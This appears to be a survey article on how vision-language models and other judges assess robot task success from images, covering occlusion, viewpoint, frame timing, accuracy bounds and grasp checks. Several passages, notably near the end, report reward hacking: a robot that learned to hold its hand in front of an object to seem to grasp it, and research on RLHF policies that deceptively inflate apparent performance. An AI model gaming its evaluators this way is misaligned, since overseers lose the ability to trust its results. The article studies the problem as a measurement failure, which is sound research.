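# Occlusion, viewpoint and timing errors in visual judgments of robot task success

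## How a robot's success is judged from images

Robot manipulation is the part of robotics that deals with handling objects, including picking up, placing, inserting, opening and pouring. Anyone training or testing such a robot needs to know after each attempt whether it completed the task. Software usually comes with tests that return a pass or a fail, but a physical task such as putting a cup on a shelf has no such built-in test, so someone has to look at the result. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that one experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of attempts, which makes human review costly, and that researchers increasingly use a model to judge success from the recording.

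That model is the judge, which papers also call a success detector, a failure detector or a verifier. An attempt, also called a rollout or episode, is one recorded try at a task, from start to stop. The policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that chooses the robot's movements. The judge normally works from images, without direct measurements of where the objects are, and the images may not show whether the attempt succeeded.

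### From instruction to verdict

A robot might be instructed to "put the cup on the shelf". The policy moves the robot's arm to the cup, closes a two-fingered gripper around it, carries it to the shelf, lowers it, opens the fingers and pulls back. An external camera, fixed outside the workspace, films the scene. A wrist camera, mounted on the arm near the gripper and moving with it, may film it too. Of the fourteen public datasets that Navasardyan and colleagues collected, most supply video from a single fixed external camera. Four include a wrist view, and two contain only a start frame and an end frame.

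Once the arm stops, software cuts the recording down to what the judge can take in. The judge that Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes is a recent example. Its input is the instruction, ten frames spaced evenly from the beginning to the end of the attempt, and the last frame from any other camera. The model computes one score for the answer "true" (*z*₁) and one for "false" (*z*₀), and a standard formula turns the pair into a probability of success:

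*p* = exp(*z*₁/*T*) / (exp(*z*₀/*T*) + exp(*z*₁/*T*))

Here *T* is a constant, 0.9 in the released version, which Chen fitted so that the probabilities would match observed success rates on validation data. The full formula also contains two offsets, both close to zero. If *p* exceeds 0.5, the verdict is success. Success means completing the task by the end of the attempt, so a dropped cup, a cup on the wrong shelf and an unfinished placement all count as failures.

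### Where the pictures mislead

A judge can misread a perfectly clear picture. Three other errors start with the images.

Suppose the recording ends with the gripper still around the cup. The fingers cover the cup's lower half, so the image does not show whether the base rests on the board or hangs a centimetre above it. Occlusion is when something blocks the camera's view of the evidence in this way. It is called self-occlusion when the robot's own gripper, hand or arm blocks the view.

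In a viewpoint error, nothing blocks the camera's view, but success and failure look alike from its position. For example, when a camera faces a shelf straight on, a cup standing on the shelf and a cup held slightly in front of it can look almost the same, because a single image does not directly record distance from the camera. A camera at the side would show the difference.

Timing errors occur when the images show the wrong moment. The last frame may show the cup upright on the board with the robot's fingers still closed around it, and the cup may topple when they open. The cup may also stand free in the last frame and roll off two seconds later. Ten frames spread over a thirty-second attempt are more than three seconds apart, which is long enough for a spill to happen between them. A final-frame judgment uses only images from the end of the attempt, so it leaves out what happened earlier.

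Chen acknowledges that, in RoboJev, the judge cannot confirm an outcome when the object or its target is out of sight, which is common in wrist-camera video, or when the video ends too soon. Sparse frames can also miss a brief contact, a spill or a recovery.

These errors overlap, as do their remedies. Opening the fingers and filming for another second would resolve the uncertainty both when the cup is hidden and when it is held in front of the shelf, because an unsupported cup falls. But if the cup has come to rest on a box just in front of the shelf, it will not fall, and only another viewpoint would show that it is not on the shelf.

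Any of these errors can cause a false success, where the judge passes a failed attempt, or a false failure, where it marks a successful attempt as failed. These terms are less ambiguous than "false positive" and "false negative", which the literature uses in opposite senses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a policy failure as a "positive", so a false positive there is a needless alarm. In work on success detection, a false positive is usually a failed attempt judged successful.

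### Rules, classifiers and vision-language models

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 judges and sorts them by the source of the judgment: a person, a written rule, a trained network, or signals inside the policy itself. People are slow and expensive, but their labels are the closest to what the task means, so most other judges are measured against them. The policy's internal signals take little extra work to obtain, but they indicate how familiar a behaviour is to the policy rather than whether the robot completed the task, such as putting a cup on a shelf.

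Written rules for judging success are used mostly in simulation. One benchmark discussed in *SPECOLA* (2026) counts an attempt as successful when each mug touches its plate and the mug's centre is higher than the plate's centre and less than 30 mm from it horizontally. Such a rule, called a success checker, uses the simulator state, which is the exact positions and contacts that a physics engine computes. Wan and colleagues consider such checks of the final state confined to simulation because a real robot's perception only estimates where the mug is. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) rescored the same attempts with corrected checkers and found that, even with exact positions, the rules can pass failed attempts and reject successful ones.

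On real robots, a trained classifier can replace the rule. *AutoEval* (2025), a system that tests policies without a person present, trains a network to classify an image as success or failure for a given task. The same method can be applied to many tasks, but each one needs its own labelled images.

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video and text as input and answers in text, can replace the separate classifiers. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) turned success detection into a visual question of the form "Did the robot successfully …?", with the task filled in. They retrained the vision layers of Flamingo, a VLM with three billion parameters, but not its language layers. Each input was a clip of eight frames, one per second. For the robot part of the study, people labelled 101,789 demonstrations of six tasks: inserting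 or removing a small, medium or large gear.

Du and colleagues compared a single VLM with six image classifiers, one tuned for each task. They scored both by balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure. With the front camera that had supplied the training images, the classifiers scored 97 to 99%, while the VLM scored 94 to 96% on insertion and 82 to 87% on removal. These figures overstate the accuracy of both because the test set contained all the training attempts plus 2,076 new ones.

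After the switch to a camera at the back of the basket, the classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 48 percentage points, and three of the six ended at 51 to 54%, barely better than guessing. The VLM's accuracy fell by fewer than 8 points on every task and was higher than the classifiers' on five of the six.

The classifiers failed because the back view was unfamiliar to them. That view evidently showed most of the evidence, since the VLM still judged about 90% of insertions correctly from it. Viewpoint error in the sense used above depends on what any judge could tell from a given camera position, and swapping cameras under a trained model does not isolate that.

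Du and colleagues also used different timing rules for different tasks. A gear can come off again within the same attempt, so they counted a gear attempt as successful only if the first clip showed failure and the last clip showed success. In a simulated household, where success meant carrying out some behaviour, one successful clip anywhere was enough. If a cup reached the shelf and then fell off as the arm withdrew, the household rule would wrongly count a success, while the gear rule would correctly count a failure if the last clip included the fall.

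Later work kept the question format. Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, retrained an open-source VLM on two robot datasets and found that a few attempts from the target setting could be enough to train an accurate judge. Transfer between settings was hard, and changes in the image hurt performance more than changes in the wording. More recently, the input has been moving from still images to video. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model judges success from raw video to catch failures in the middle of a task.

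### What hangs on the verdict

In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and reward, the judgment of success can serve as the reward. A false success then rewards the robot for failing. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested false successes and false failures separately by flipping rewards at set rates, and found that false successes hurt learning far more. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found false successes more harmful, in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

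Random flips in the judge's verdicts are probably less harmful than occlusion errors, which can depend on the robot's posture. If a certain arm posture hides the cup and the judge tends to output "success" in that case, the policy will usually be rewarded for taking up that posture. Wan and colleagues warn of policies that earn a "success" verdict without doing the task, although they add that robotics researchers have hardly begun to measure the extent of this problem with learned judges.

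Researchers also use verdicts to filter training data, so that a new policy imitates only the attempts judged successful. A false success adds a failed attempt to the examples, while a false failure only discards a usable one. Du and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations that their VLM had accepted, and the policies succeeded in 55 to 75% of trials, with 20 trials per task. For one task, they also trained a policy on demonstrations filtered by the more accurate classifier. It succeeded in 33 of 100 harder trials, compared with 30 of 100 for the policy trained with the VLM as the filter. They took this as preliminary evidence that a somewhat worse judge need not mean a much worse policy. A gap of three successes in 100 trials is compatible with no difference or with a considerable one.

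A third use is ranking versions of a policy. Testing one version of a general-purpose policy across many tasks can take several days of human time, according to *AutoEval*, so an automatic judge is attractive, but its errors may rank the wrong version first. The last use is during operation, when the verdict decides whether the robot stops, retries or goes on to the next step. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, cite Inner Monologue, a system that adds a success detector's output to the text from which a language model picks the robot's next action. If the robot is placing a cup, a false success makes it move on while the cup is still on the floor, and a false failure makes it reach again for a cup already in place, which it may knock down.

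### A worked example

Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts to put a cup on a shelf and 20 succeed. A judge recognises 95% of the successes and 60% of the failures, so its balanced accuracy is (0.95 + 0.60)/2 = 0.775. The best of the thirteen judges tested by Navasardyan and colleagues averaged a similar 0.77. They also found that judges tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous.

The judge passes 19 of the 20 real successes and 32 (40%) of the 80 failures. It therefore reports 51 successes, of which only 19 (37%) are real. The results table shows a success rate of 51% for a policy that actually succeeds 20% of the time.

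Because failures outnumber successes four to one, a moderate error rate on failures produces more false successes than true ones. Plain accuracy would hide this problem, since a judge that always answered "failure" would be right in 80 cases out of 100, against 67 for the judge above. Balanced accuracy gives the always-"failure" judge 0.50, the same as random guessing. However, it does not show which way a judge errs, because a second judge with the two shares swapped would get the same score as the first.

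| For 100 attempts, 20 of them successful | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes recognised | 95% | 60% |
| Failures recognised | 60% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Successes reported | 51 | 16 |
| Real successes among those reported | 19 (37%) | 12 (75%) |
| Real successes missed | 1 | 8 |

If judge A is used to filter training data, it keeps 51 attempts, and the new policy would learn from 32 failures among them. That is a failure rate of 63%, compared with 80% in the unfiltered data. Judge B's selection has a much lower share of failures, but it discards eight successful attempts.

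A and B could even be the same model with different thresholds. When a judge outputs a probability, someone must choose the threshold above which it counts as success, and raising that threshold reduces false successes but increases false failures. *VLAW* (2026), a method for training robot policies, used a high threshold because its VLM called too many failed attempts successes when asked for a plain yes or no. It accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. False successes dropped markedly, though in a check of only 40 hand-labelled attempts.

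AUROC, the other common measure, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.50 for chance and 1 for perfect ordering. A high AUROC means that the scores separate successes from failures well, but a threshold of 0.5 may still be in the wrong place.

If judge A's two shares were known and constant, its inflated success rates could be corrected. For a policy with a true success rate of *s*, the reported rate is 0.95*s* + 0.40(1 − *s*), or 0.40 + 0.55*s*, which can be solved for *s*. A policy that never succeeds would score 40%, and a real gap of 20 points between two policies would shrink to 11, but their order would not change.

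Error rates that come from the camera depend on what the policy does in front of it. Suppose a second policy succeeds 30 times in 100, and judge A still counts 95% of successes and 40% of failures as successes. Its average count is 28.5 + 28 = 56.5. The first policy succeeds only 20 times in 100, but it often stops with the fingers around the cup, and the judge recognises only half of its failures. Its average count is now 19 + 40 = 59, so the worse policy ranks first.

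## What a camera view and a few frames can establish in principle

A judge may miss half of a policy's failures because it is a weak model, or because those failures look just like successes in the images. In the second case, no other model would do better with the same images. Geometry and probability show how such limits arise and how large they can be.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the world has a state, and whoever acts or judges receives only an observation that depends on it. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) describes robot manipulation this way. The state *s* covers the whole scene, including where the cup is and what it touches. The observation *O*(*s*) consists of the images from *N* cameras, and the judge receives a sequence of these observations and the written goal.

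Whether the cup stands on the shelf depends on the state *s*, but the judge has only the images *O*(*s*). If a successful state *s*₁ and a failed state *s*₂ give the same images, so that *O*(*s*₁) = *O*(*s*₂), the judge cannot tell them apart. An extra camera adds images to *O*(*s*), which may distinguish the two states, and any states that the existing cameras already distinguish remain distinguishable.

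### The accuracy ceiling

When successful and failed attempts can produce the same image, the effect on judgments of success depends on how often this happens, which the total variation distance (TV) measures. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of images, between the probability that a successful attempt produces an image in the set and the probability that a failed attempt does. It is 0 if successes and failures produce every image equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same image.

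A judge picks out one such set, namely the images it passes. If it passes a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures, then *a* − *b* cannot exceed TV, and so:

balanced accuracy = ½(*a* + 1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*) ≤ ½ + ½TV

*Parallel Total Variation Distance Estimation with Neural Networks for Merging Over-Clusterings* (Reiser, Schlötterer and Granitzer, 2019) uses this relation with balanced accuracy because the ratio of the two classes then cancels out. The relation is equivalent to Le Cam's lemma, under which the two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies the lemma to the detection of AI-generated content.

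Suppose that every successful attempt ends with the fingers around the cup and the cup's base out of sight. In a share *q* = 0.3 of failures, the cup is hanging just above the shelf, but the final picture is exactly the same. The other 70% are clearly failures. TV is then 0.7 and the ceiling is 1 − *q*/2 = 0.85. The best judge passes everything that looks like a success, so among 100 attempts with 20 successes, it reports 44 successes, of which 24 are false.

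The formula 1 − *q*/2 holds only if the shared picture is at least as common among successes as among failures. If 30% of failures but only 10% of successes end with the fingers closed, the best judge marks every attempt with closed fingers as a failure. It misjudges a tenth of the successes and none of the failures, so the ceiling rises to 0.95. The judge still cannot see the cup's base and is relying on how the policy tends to behave, so this advantage may disappear when the policy changes.

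AUROC has its own upper limit, ½ + TV − ½TV², which *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses for the best possible detector. When TV is 0.7, the limit is 0.955. A judge can reach it if 30% of successes look the same as 30% of failures and the images clearly show the outcome of every other attempt. An AUROC of 0.95 is therefore possible even when the images don't reveal 30% of failures. In the cup example, the best AUROC is only 0.85 because every success looks like the hidden failures.

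A judge can mistake failures for successes even when their images don't match exactly. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) derives a bound for software that tries to tell students' essays from machine-written text, and the same mathematics applies to judging robot tasks from images. If a share *q* of failures are of types whose image distributions are within a total variation distance δ of the distribution for successes, a judge that recognises a share β of successes must pass at least *q*(β − δ) of all failures. With *q* = 0.3, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.95, the judge must pass at least 27% of failures.

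### Why more reasoning does not raise it

However long a VLM reasons before it answers, it cannot get more information about the outcome of an attempt from the images than they contain. This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory by which processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. If a successful and a failed attempt give identical images, longer reasoning may change the verdict on both, but it cannot help the VLM tell which one succeeded.

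Reasoning can lose information. *MIRL* (2026) considers VLMs that first describe an image and then reason from the description. It argues, by analogy with the data processing inequality, that the answer can hold no more information about the image than the description does. If the description leaves out a shadow under a cup, later steps are unlikely to recover it.

Background knowledge does not raise the ceiling either, because the ceiling is already set by a judge that knows exactly how often each image comes from a successful attempt. Most judges presumably score below their ceiling, and knowledge and reasoning can still help them.

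Measured accuracy gives only a lower bound on the best accuracy the images allow. Garland points out that if a classifier has accuracy *a* on balanced classes, TV is at least 2*a* − 1. Chen reports that RoboJev had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 attempts by a robot model included in its training. Leaving sampling error aside, TV was therefore at least 0.90, so those images hid little about the outcomes. On 459 attempts from unfamiliar labs and robots, RoboJev scored 78.2%, which shows only that TV was at least 0.56. Those images may have hidden many outcomes, or RoboJev may have misjudged clear images.

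More images can raise the best achievable accuracy if they add new evidence. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that enough independent samples will separate two sources even when a single sample barely does. But successive frames of a motionless cup from a fixed camera are far from independent. If the robot's fingers hide the cup's base in one frame, they hide it in all of them, so a hundred frames contain hardly more evidence than one.

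### Height and distance on one line of sight

Every point along a line of sight lands on the same camera pixel. Suppose a gripper holds a cup at height *h* above a table, and a camera looks at the cup at an angle θ below the horizontal. The line of sight through the cup meets the table a distance *h*/tan θ beyond the point directly below the cup. For a distant camera at 30°, a cup held 3 cm above the table therefore falls on the same pixels as one standing on the table about 5.2 cm farther back. At 10° the distance is 17 cm, and at 60° it is 1.7 cm. From directly overhead there is no sideways shift, and raising the cup only makes it look larger.

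Apparent size also helps distinguish the two positions when the camera is close. At 30° they are 6 cm apart along the line of sight, so from 1 m away the farther cup looks about 6% smaller. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a cup 8 cm wide would span 48 pixels in the nearer position and about 45 in the farther one. A judge can use this difference only if it knows the cup's width to within a few per cent. Shadows may also reveal the cup's height.

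The same ambiguity also misleads people. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), human evaluators compared video clips of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback when evaluators see only part of what happens. They proved that, under certain conditions, this training is guaranteed to produce policies that deceptively inflate their apparent performance, put effort into impressing the evaluators, or both. Accounting for the evaluators' limited view sometimes solves the problem, but in other realistic cases the feedback still cannot fully determine the goal.

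A second camera sees the first camera's line of sight from the side, as a line instead of a point. If the two viewing directions differ by 90°, the 6 cm between the two possible positions spans 36 pixels in the second image, at a distance of 1 m and a focal length of 600 pixels. If they differ by 10°, it spans about six pixels. This calculation assumes that both cameras can see the cup, but a gripper may hide the base from both. Experiments are needed to show whether a judge uses the extra view well.

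### Gaps of a few millimetres

Even from the right direction, the evidence can be too small to see. An object of size *x* at distance *Z* spans *f*·*x*/*Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Intel calculates *f* as half the image width divided by the tangent of half the horizontal field of view. For an image 1,280 pixels wide and a field of view of 90°, *f* is 640. If we round that to 600, a 2 mm gap between a cup and a table spans 1.2 pixels when seen from 1 m.

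That figure is for a camera level with the tabletop. An image from a camera looking down at 30° shows no gap, because the line of sight passes under the front rim and meets the table behind the rim. The cup instead appears to stand 3.5 mm farther back.

Shrinking the image makes this worse. Grislain and colleagues put four moments of an attempt side by side in one picture for their VLM. Scaling such a strip down to the width of a single frame would reduce the effective focal length from 600 to 150 pixels and the gap from 1.2 to 0.3 pixels. A gap smaller than a pixel can still change the brightness of an edge, so it may be detectable, but blur and noise can easily hide such a faint change.

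Depth cameras measure distance directly, and many do it by stereo. Two lenses a distance *B* apart, called the baseline, photograph the same spot, and the camera finds how many pixels the spot shifts between the two images. This shift, the disparity *d*, gives the distance *Z* = *f*·*B*/*d*. An error δ*d* in matching the images causes a distance error of

δ*Z* = *Z*² · δ*d* / (*f* · *B*)

Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues (2017), in *Intel® RealSense™ Stereoscopic Depth Cameras*, put δ*d* at about 0.1 pixel. RealSense, whose depth cameras are widely used in robotics, lists a baseline of about 50 mm for its D435. With *f* = 600 pixels and *Z* = 1,000 mm, the error is 1,000² × 0.1 / (600 × 50), or 3.3 mm, which is more than the 2 mm gap. The error grows with the square of the distance, so it is 0.8 mm at half a metre and 13 mm at two metres. A baseline of 200 mm would reduce the error at one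 metre to 0.8 mm.

Measured error grows with distance in the same way. When Keselman and colleagues pointed an older camera, the R200, at a flat wall, its readings scattered around the best-fit plane by 2.1 mm at 1 m and 8.0 mm at 2 m. A flat wall is an easy target, but the R200 also wrongly closed gaps narrower than five pixels between edges, or about 1% of the distance. At 1 m, it would therefore miss openings of up to a centimetre.

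Poor calibration adds further error. In an example from RealSense, a D435's readings near 1 m were off by about 1.2%, or 12 mm, and by only about 0.2% after recalibration. A constant offset largely cancels when software compares the cup with the table in the same depth image, but random scatter remains. The camera may return no depth at all on glass.

### Events between frames

If software takes *N* evenly spaced frames from an attempt of *T* seconds, including the first and last moments, the gap between frames is *T*/(*N* − 1). Suppose a robot carries a cup for a minute and at a random moment knocks it against a vase for one second. If the gap is longer than the knock, the chance that a frame shows the knock is the knock's length divided by the gap.

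Chen gives RoboJev ten frames but compares it with commercial models that receive only four, evenly spaced from the start of the attempt to the end. In a one-minute attempt, those frames are 20 seconds apart.

| Illustration: frames from a 60 s attempt | Gap | Chance of catching a 1 s event | Ceiling if 20% of failures are such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 s | 5% | 0.905 |
| 10 | 6.7 s | 15% | 0.915 |
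| 32 | 1.9 s | 52% | 0.952 |

An event that starts in the last second counts as caught here, because it is still going on in the final frame. If the event must also end within the minute, the chances fall slightly, to 3%, 14% and 51%. Catching it with certainty takes 61 frames, one per second. Catching a contact that lasts a fifth of a second would take 301.

The last column gives the highest accuracy a judge could reach given the missed events. This ceiling assumes that the judge recognises the knock whenever a frame shows it, that attempts with an unseen knock look like successes, and that all other failures are unmistakable. With ten frames the hidden share is *q* = 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17, so the ceiling is 0.915. Going from four frames to ten barely changes the ceiling, because both miss most of the knocks.

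These odds apply only to events that leave no trace. If the cup spills or breaks the vase, the puddle or the pieces are still there at the end, and a single final frame can show them if the camera has a clear view. More frames matter for a brief touch, a button that springs back, or a cup that the robot drops and picks up again when the instruction forbids dropping it.

Some actions leave only temporary evidence. If pressing a button for one second turns on a lamp for the next ten, the evidence lasts eleven seconds. Ten frames are certain to capture some of it, while four have a 55% chance. If a cup falls after the recording stops, no frame will show the fall.

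### What the calculations leave open

None of this shows how often real attempts fall into these cases. The ceiling of 0.85 follows from *q* = 0.3, but *q* itself cannot be derived from theory. It depends on the task, the camera, the recording and the policy. Garland likewise treats the overlap between students' writing and machine text as impossible to estimate from theory alone.

A count by Chen suggests that unclear outcomes are common. One person labelled 200 robot videos, each from a different public dataset, and marked 65 (32.5%) as ambiguous. This percentage is not an estimate of *q*, which is a share of failures, because nobody knows how many of the 65 attempts failed. Chen also did not check whether a second person would mark the same videos as ambiguous.

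Estimating *q* requires attempts whose outcomes are known independently of the images being tested. Simulation can provide such attempts. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) uses it to compare how well vision and the robot's own joint readings reveal failures logged as successes.

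## Grasping experiments in which the gripper hides the object

Whether a grasp succeeds depends on contact between the object and the inner faces of the fingers, but the closing fingers hide those surfaces from the camera. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a gripper that appears closed but never makes contact as one of the less obvious failures in ordinary robot operation.

A robot can find out what it holds without looking at its closed hand. For example, it can open its fingers over a bin and check whether anything falls out. Researchers used tests of this kind to label more than a million grasps, so the labels do not depend on what a camera saw while the hand was closed.

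### Firm grip, empty hand, weak grip

Once the fingers stop moving, the robot may have a firm grip on the object, a weak grip on an edge or a loose part, or no grip at all.

| | Firm grip | Empty hand | Weak grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| External camera | Object partly visible at the fingers | Fingers closed, but an object behind them can seem to be in the hand | Often the same as a firm grip |
| Wrist camera | Object keeps its place in the image as the arm moves | Bare fingertips, with the object left behind when the arm moves | Same as a firm grip until the object slips |
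| Gripper opening | Width of the object | Near zero | Width of whatever the fingers caught |
| After lifting | Object is in the air | Object is still on the table | Object may rise and then fall |

A wrist camera looks along the fingers, so it sees the top of the object better than the surfaces the fingers touch. A large object can fill the image. A hand with more than two fingers usually covers more of the object, and its grip cannot be described by a single opening width.

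Amargant, Hönig and Vincze (2025), in *Sim2Real Transfer for Vision-Based Grasp Verification*, measured how well models can tell from a camera image whether a gripper is holding an object. They used a Toyota household robot with a camera in its head that views the gripper. Of their 518 photographs, 158 showed an empty, fully closed gripper, 150 showed a gripper holding a rigid object, and 210 showed one holding a deformable object, such as clothing, paper or a crisp packet. They compared GPT-4o, a general-purpose VLM from 2024, with GraspCheckNet, their own classifier trained on synthetic images.

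GPT-4o recognised 95% of the empty hands and 95% of the rigid objects, but only 78% of the deformable objects, possibly because fingers squeezing a tissue almost meet, as they do in an empty hand. GraspCheckNet recognised 87% of the rigid objects and 83% of the deformable ones, but it reported an object in a quarter of the empty hands. These figures give a balanced accuracy of about 0.90 for GPT-4o and about 0.80 for GraspCheckNet.

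The photographs did not include a separate class for weak grips. The robot also held its arm out in front of its head, which gives a better view than most external cameras get during a task. The scores therefore measure performance on an easier task than judging whether a grasp will hold.

### Labels without a view of the closed hand

Pinto and Gupta (2015), in *Supersizing Self-supervision*, had a two-armed Baxter robot make 50,567 grasp attempts over 700 hours. After each attempt, the arm rose 20 cm and software labelled the result using the gripper's force sensor. Cameras recorded everything, but the software did not use the footage for labelling.

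Of the 40,287 random attempts, 3,245 (8%) counted as successes. Because successes were so rare, even a low rate of false successes would matter. If the sensor had recorded 1% of the failures as successes, it would have added about 370 false labels, equal to more than a tenth of all the recorded successes.

Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, collected about 800,000 grasp attempts in two months, with between 6 and 14 robots running at a time. People only switched on the system and changed the objects. The first check counted a grasp as successful if the gripper's fingers stayed more than 1 cm apart. This often missed thin objects, so the researchers added a drop test. The arm moved out of the camera's view, and the camera photographed the bin. The robot then opened its hand over the bin, and the camera took a second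 photograph. If the two photographs differed, something had fallen out of the hand.

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used the drop test to label grasp attempts in *QT-Opt*. Seven robots made 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot hours, and the final policy succeeded in 96% of attempts on unfamiliar objects. The researchers reviewed 28 attempts that the test had labelled as failures and found that three had succeeded. They explained that the test can miss small objects.

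This review covered only attempts labelled as failures, so it could not find false successes. The main test had 714 attempts, and about 686 of them passed. If 1% of those passes were wrong, the test would have missed about seven failures and caught 25, a miss rate of 22%. Kalashnikov and colleagues conclude that their method can learn a very good policy despite a little noise in the reward, but the errors they found were false failures, which are less harmful than false successes.

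One of their test objects was a soft toy octopus, which the robot lifted with a weak grip on a tentacle. The policy ended the attempt while the gripper still appeared to be holding the toy, but the octopus slipped out as the arm continued upwards. The drop test correctly recorded a failure, whereas the last image before the policy stopped would have suggested a success. The researchers note that ending attempts at a greater height could have made the policy's feedback more robust.

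### Blind spots of the checks

Researchers still use the gripper opening to judge grasps. In *DISF* (2025), a method for planning grasps, the robot lifts the object, sends a second closing command, waits one second and counts a success if the fingers are still more than 3 mm apart. If the object slipped out during the lift, the second command closes the fingers fully and the grasp counts as a failure. A pencil passes this threshold but would fail one of 1 cm, and a bank card fails both. Neither threshold would work on Pinto and Gupta's gripper, because its fingers never came closer than 37 mm, which also meant it could not hold thin objects.

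The drop test has the opposite weakness, because any change in the bin can look like a dropped object. A ball still rolling after a failed grasp could produce a false success. The test can also miss a successful grasp if the object sticks to the fingers or lands outside the camera's view. Pinto and Gupta noticed that dropped objects sometimes bounced or rolled off the table. Requiring a larger difference between the photographs would prevent some false successes, but the test would then miss more small objects.

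The photographs must also be taken at the right moments. In *OPA-Pack* (2025), a system for packing boxes, separate program threads control the camera and the arm, so the camera may take its picture while the arm is still in the workspace. In a drop test, an arm that appeared in only one of the two photographs would count as a difference between them.

Combining checks does not remove all these errors. Levine and colleagues' description suggests that a grasp counted as successful if it passed either check. If so, the drop test could catch successful grasps of thin objects that the first check had missed, but it could not correct a false success from the first check when the fingers had stayed open for some other reason, such as a jam.

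Some newer systems look for evidence that the object moves with the gripper. *AGM* (2026), which tracks the steps a robot has completed, uses two such checks. One requires the gripper to rise 3 cm while still carrying a load. The other follows a grid of 36 image points around the grasp and requires movement of more than 8 pixels, about half of what a 3 cm lift produces at that camera distance. Point tracking has to distinguish the object from the gripper, since the fingers rise even when empty.

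*Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties* (2026) describes a system that checks how an object sits in the gripper by comparing its outline with the expected one. If they do not match, the robot tries again. The system does not use the measured position to correct the next movement, partly because it is difficult to inspect a held object from all angles. For the same reason, the check can miss a shift or rotation that barely changes the outline.

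When a language model controls the robot, written instructions can require such checks. *Real2Gym* (2026) requires the model to inspect the camera images and the gripper state before lifting. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tests GPT-6 Astra on robot manipulation, has stricter instructions. They state that a completed closing command does not establish a stable grasp, and they require the model to watch how the object responds to later motion.

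### Suction grippers

A suction cup completely hides its contact with the object, but air pressure can show whether the cup has sealed. *CLAP* (2026) describes a pressure sensor, costing a few dollars, on the air line of a suction gripper. The line drops to the pump's vacuum limit when the cup is sealed, stays at atmospheric pressure when it is open, and has a third range in between. *OPA-Pack* uses vacuum pressure to detect failed picks, which made up 2% of its attempts, and then scans the scene and tries again.

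A seal only proves that the cup is pressed against some surface. An apple, for example, can seal the cup while still hanging from the tree. Krueger, Rosette and Davidson (2026), in *An analysis of sensor selection for fruit picking with suction-based grippers*, recorded 83 picks in a commercial orchard. Every pick began with the cup attached to the apple, but 11 failed. The researchers measured force, bending of the cup, vacuum pressure and distance. Their best classifier identified the state of the pick from short stretches of these readings with 91% accuracy. Force was the best evidence of success, because the load on the arm changes when the stem breaks.

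The test set held only a tenth of the picks, about eight, so it probably contained one or two failures. Krueger and colleagues argue that vision alone cannot reliably detect small slips or the moment the stem breaks. But their reference labels came from four people who watched video from several cameras, and their timings of the break or slip differed by only 0.16 seconds on average (one standard deviation). People could evidently see these events well enough to label them when they studied several views afterwards. The experiment did not test whether a model could do the same from one camera during the pick.

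### From one robot to other tasks

Each of these checks can work well for the robot and objects it was designed for. The drop test suited Levine's robots because picking up any object counted as success, the bin was always in the same place and the objects didn't break when dropped, but it wouldn't work for a full cup of water.

Most of the checks also don't identify which object the robot is holding. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) found that robot policies acted on the wrong object 30% of the time in cluttered simulated scenes. A gripper holding the wrong mug still has the right opening, load or pressure. A camera is better suited to identifying the mug, although Guru and colleagues report that VLM judges also struggled to classify picking attempts in these scenes. If the instruction is to put a cup on a shelf, even a perfect grasp check shows only whether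 the robot picked up the cup.

### The hand in front of the camera

The simulated robot in OpenAI's 2017 account, which held its hand between the camera and the object, learned from people's comparisons of video clips. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". A neural network learns to predict a reward for each moment of a clip. If the predicted rewards of the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

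*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

The policy then learns to maximise the predicted reward, including any reward for clips in which the hand only seems to hold the object. The paper contains no grasping task. OpenAI describes the case only in its post, without saying how often the robot did this or how many comparisons led to it.

Training a policy can make a rare judging error common. Suppose an untrained policy grasps the object in 5% of attempts, only holds the gripper in front of the object in 1%, and obviously fails in the other 94%. The judge passes the first two groups because they look the same. Only one failure in 95 is hidden, so the accuracy ceiling from the previous section, 1 − *q*/2, is 0.995.

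Now suppose that training removes everything the judge rejects and leaves the other two behaviours in their original proportions. One attempt in six is then a false grasp. Every remaining failure looks like a success, so the ceiling falls to 0.50. With the same camera, a judge that was almost perfect on the old policy can do no better than chance on the new one.

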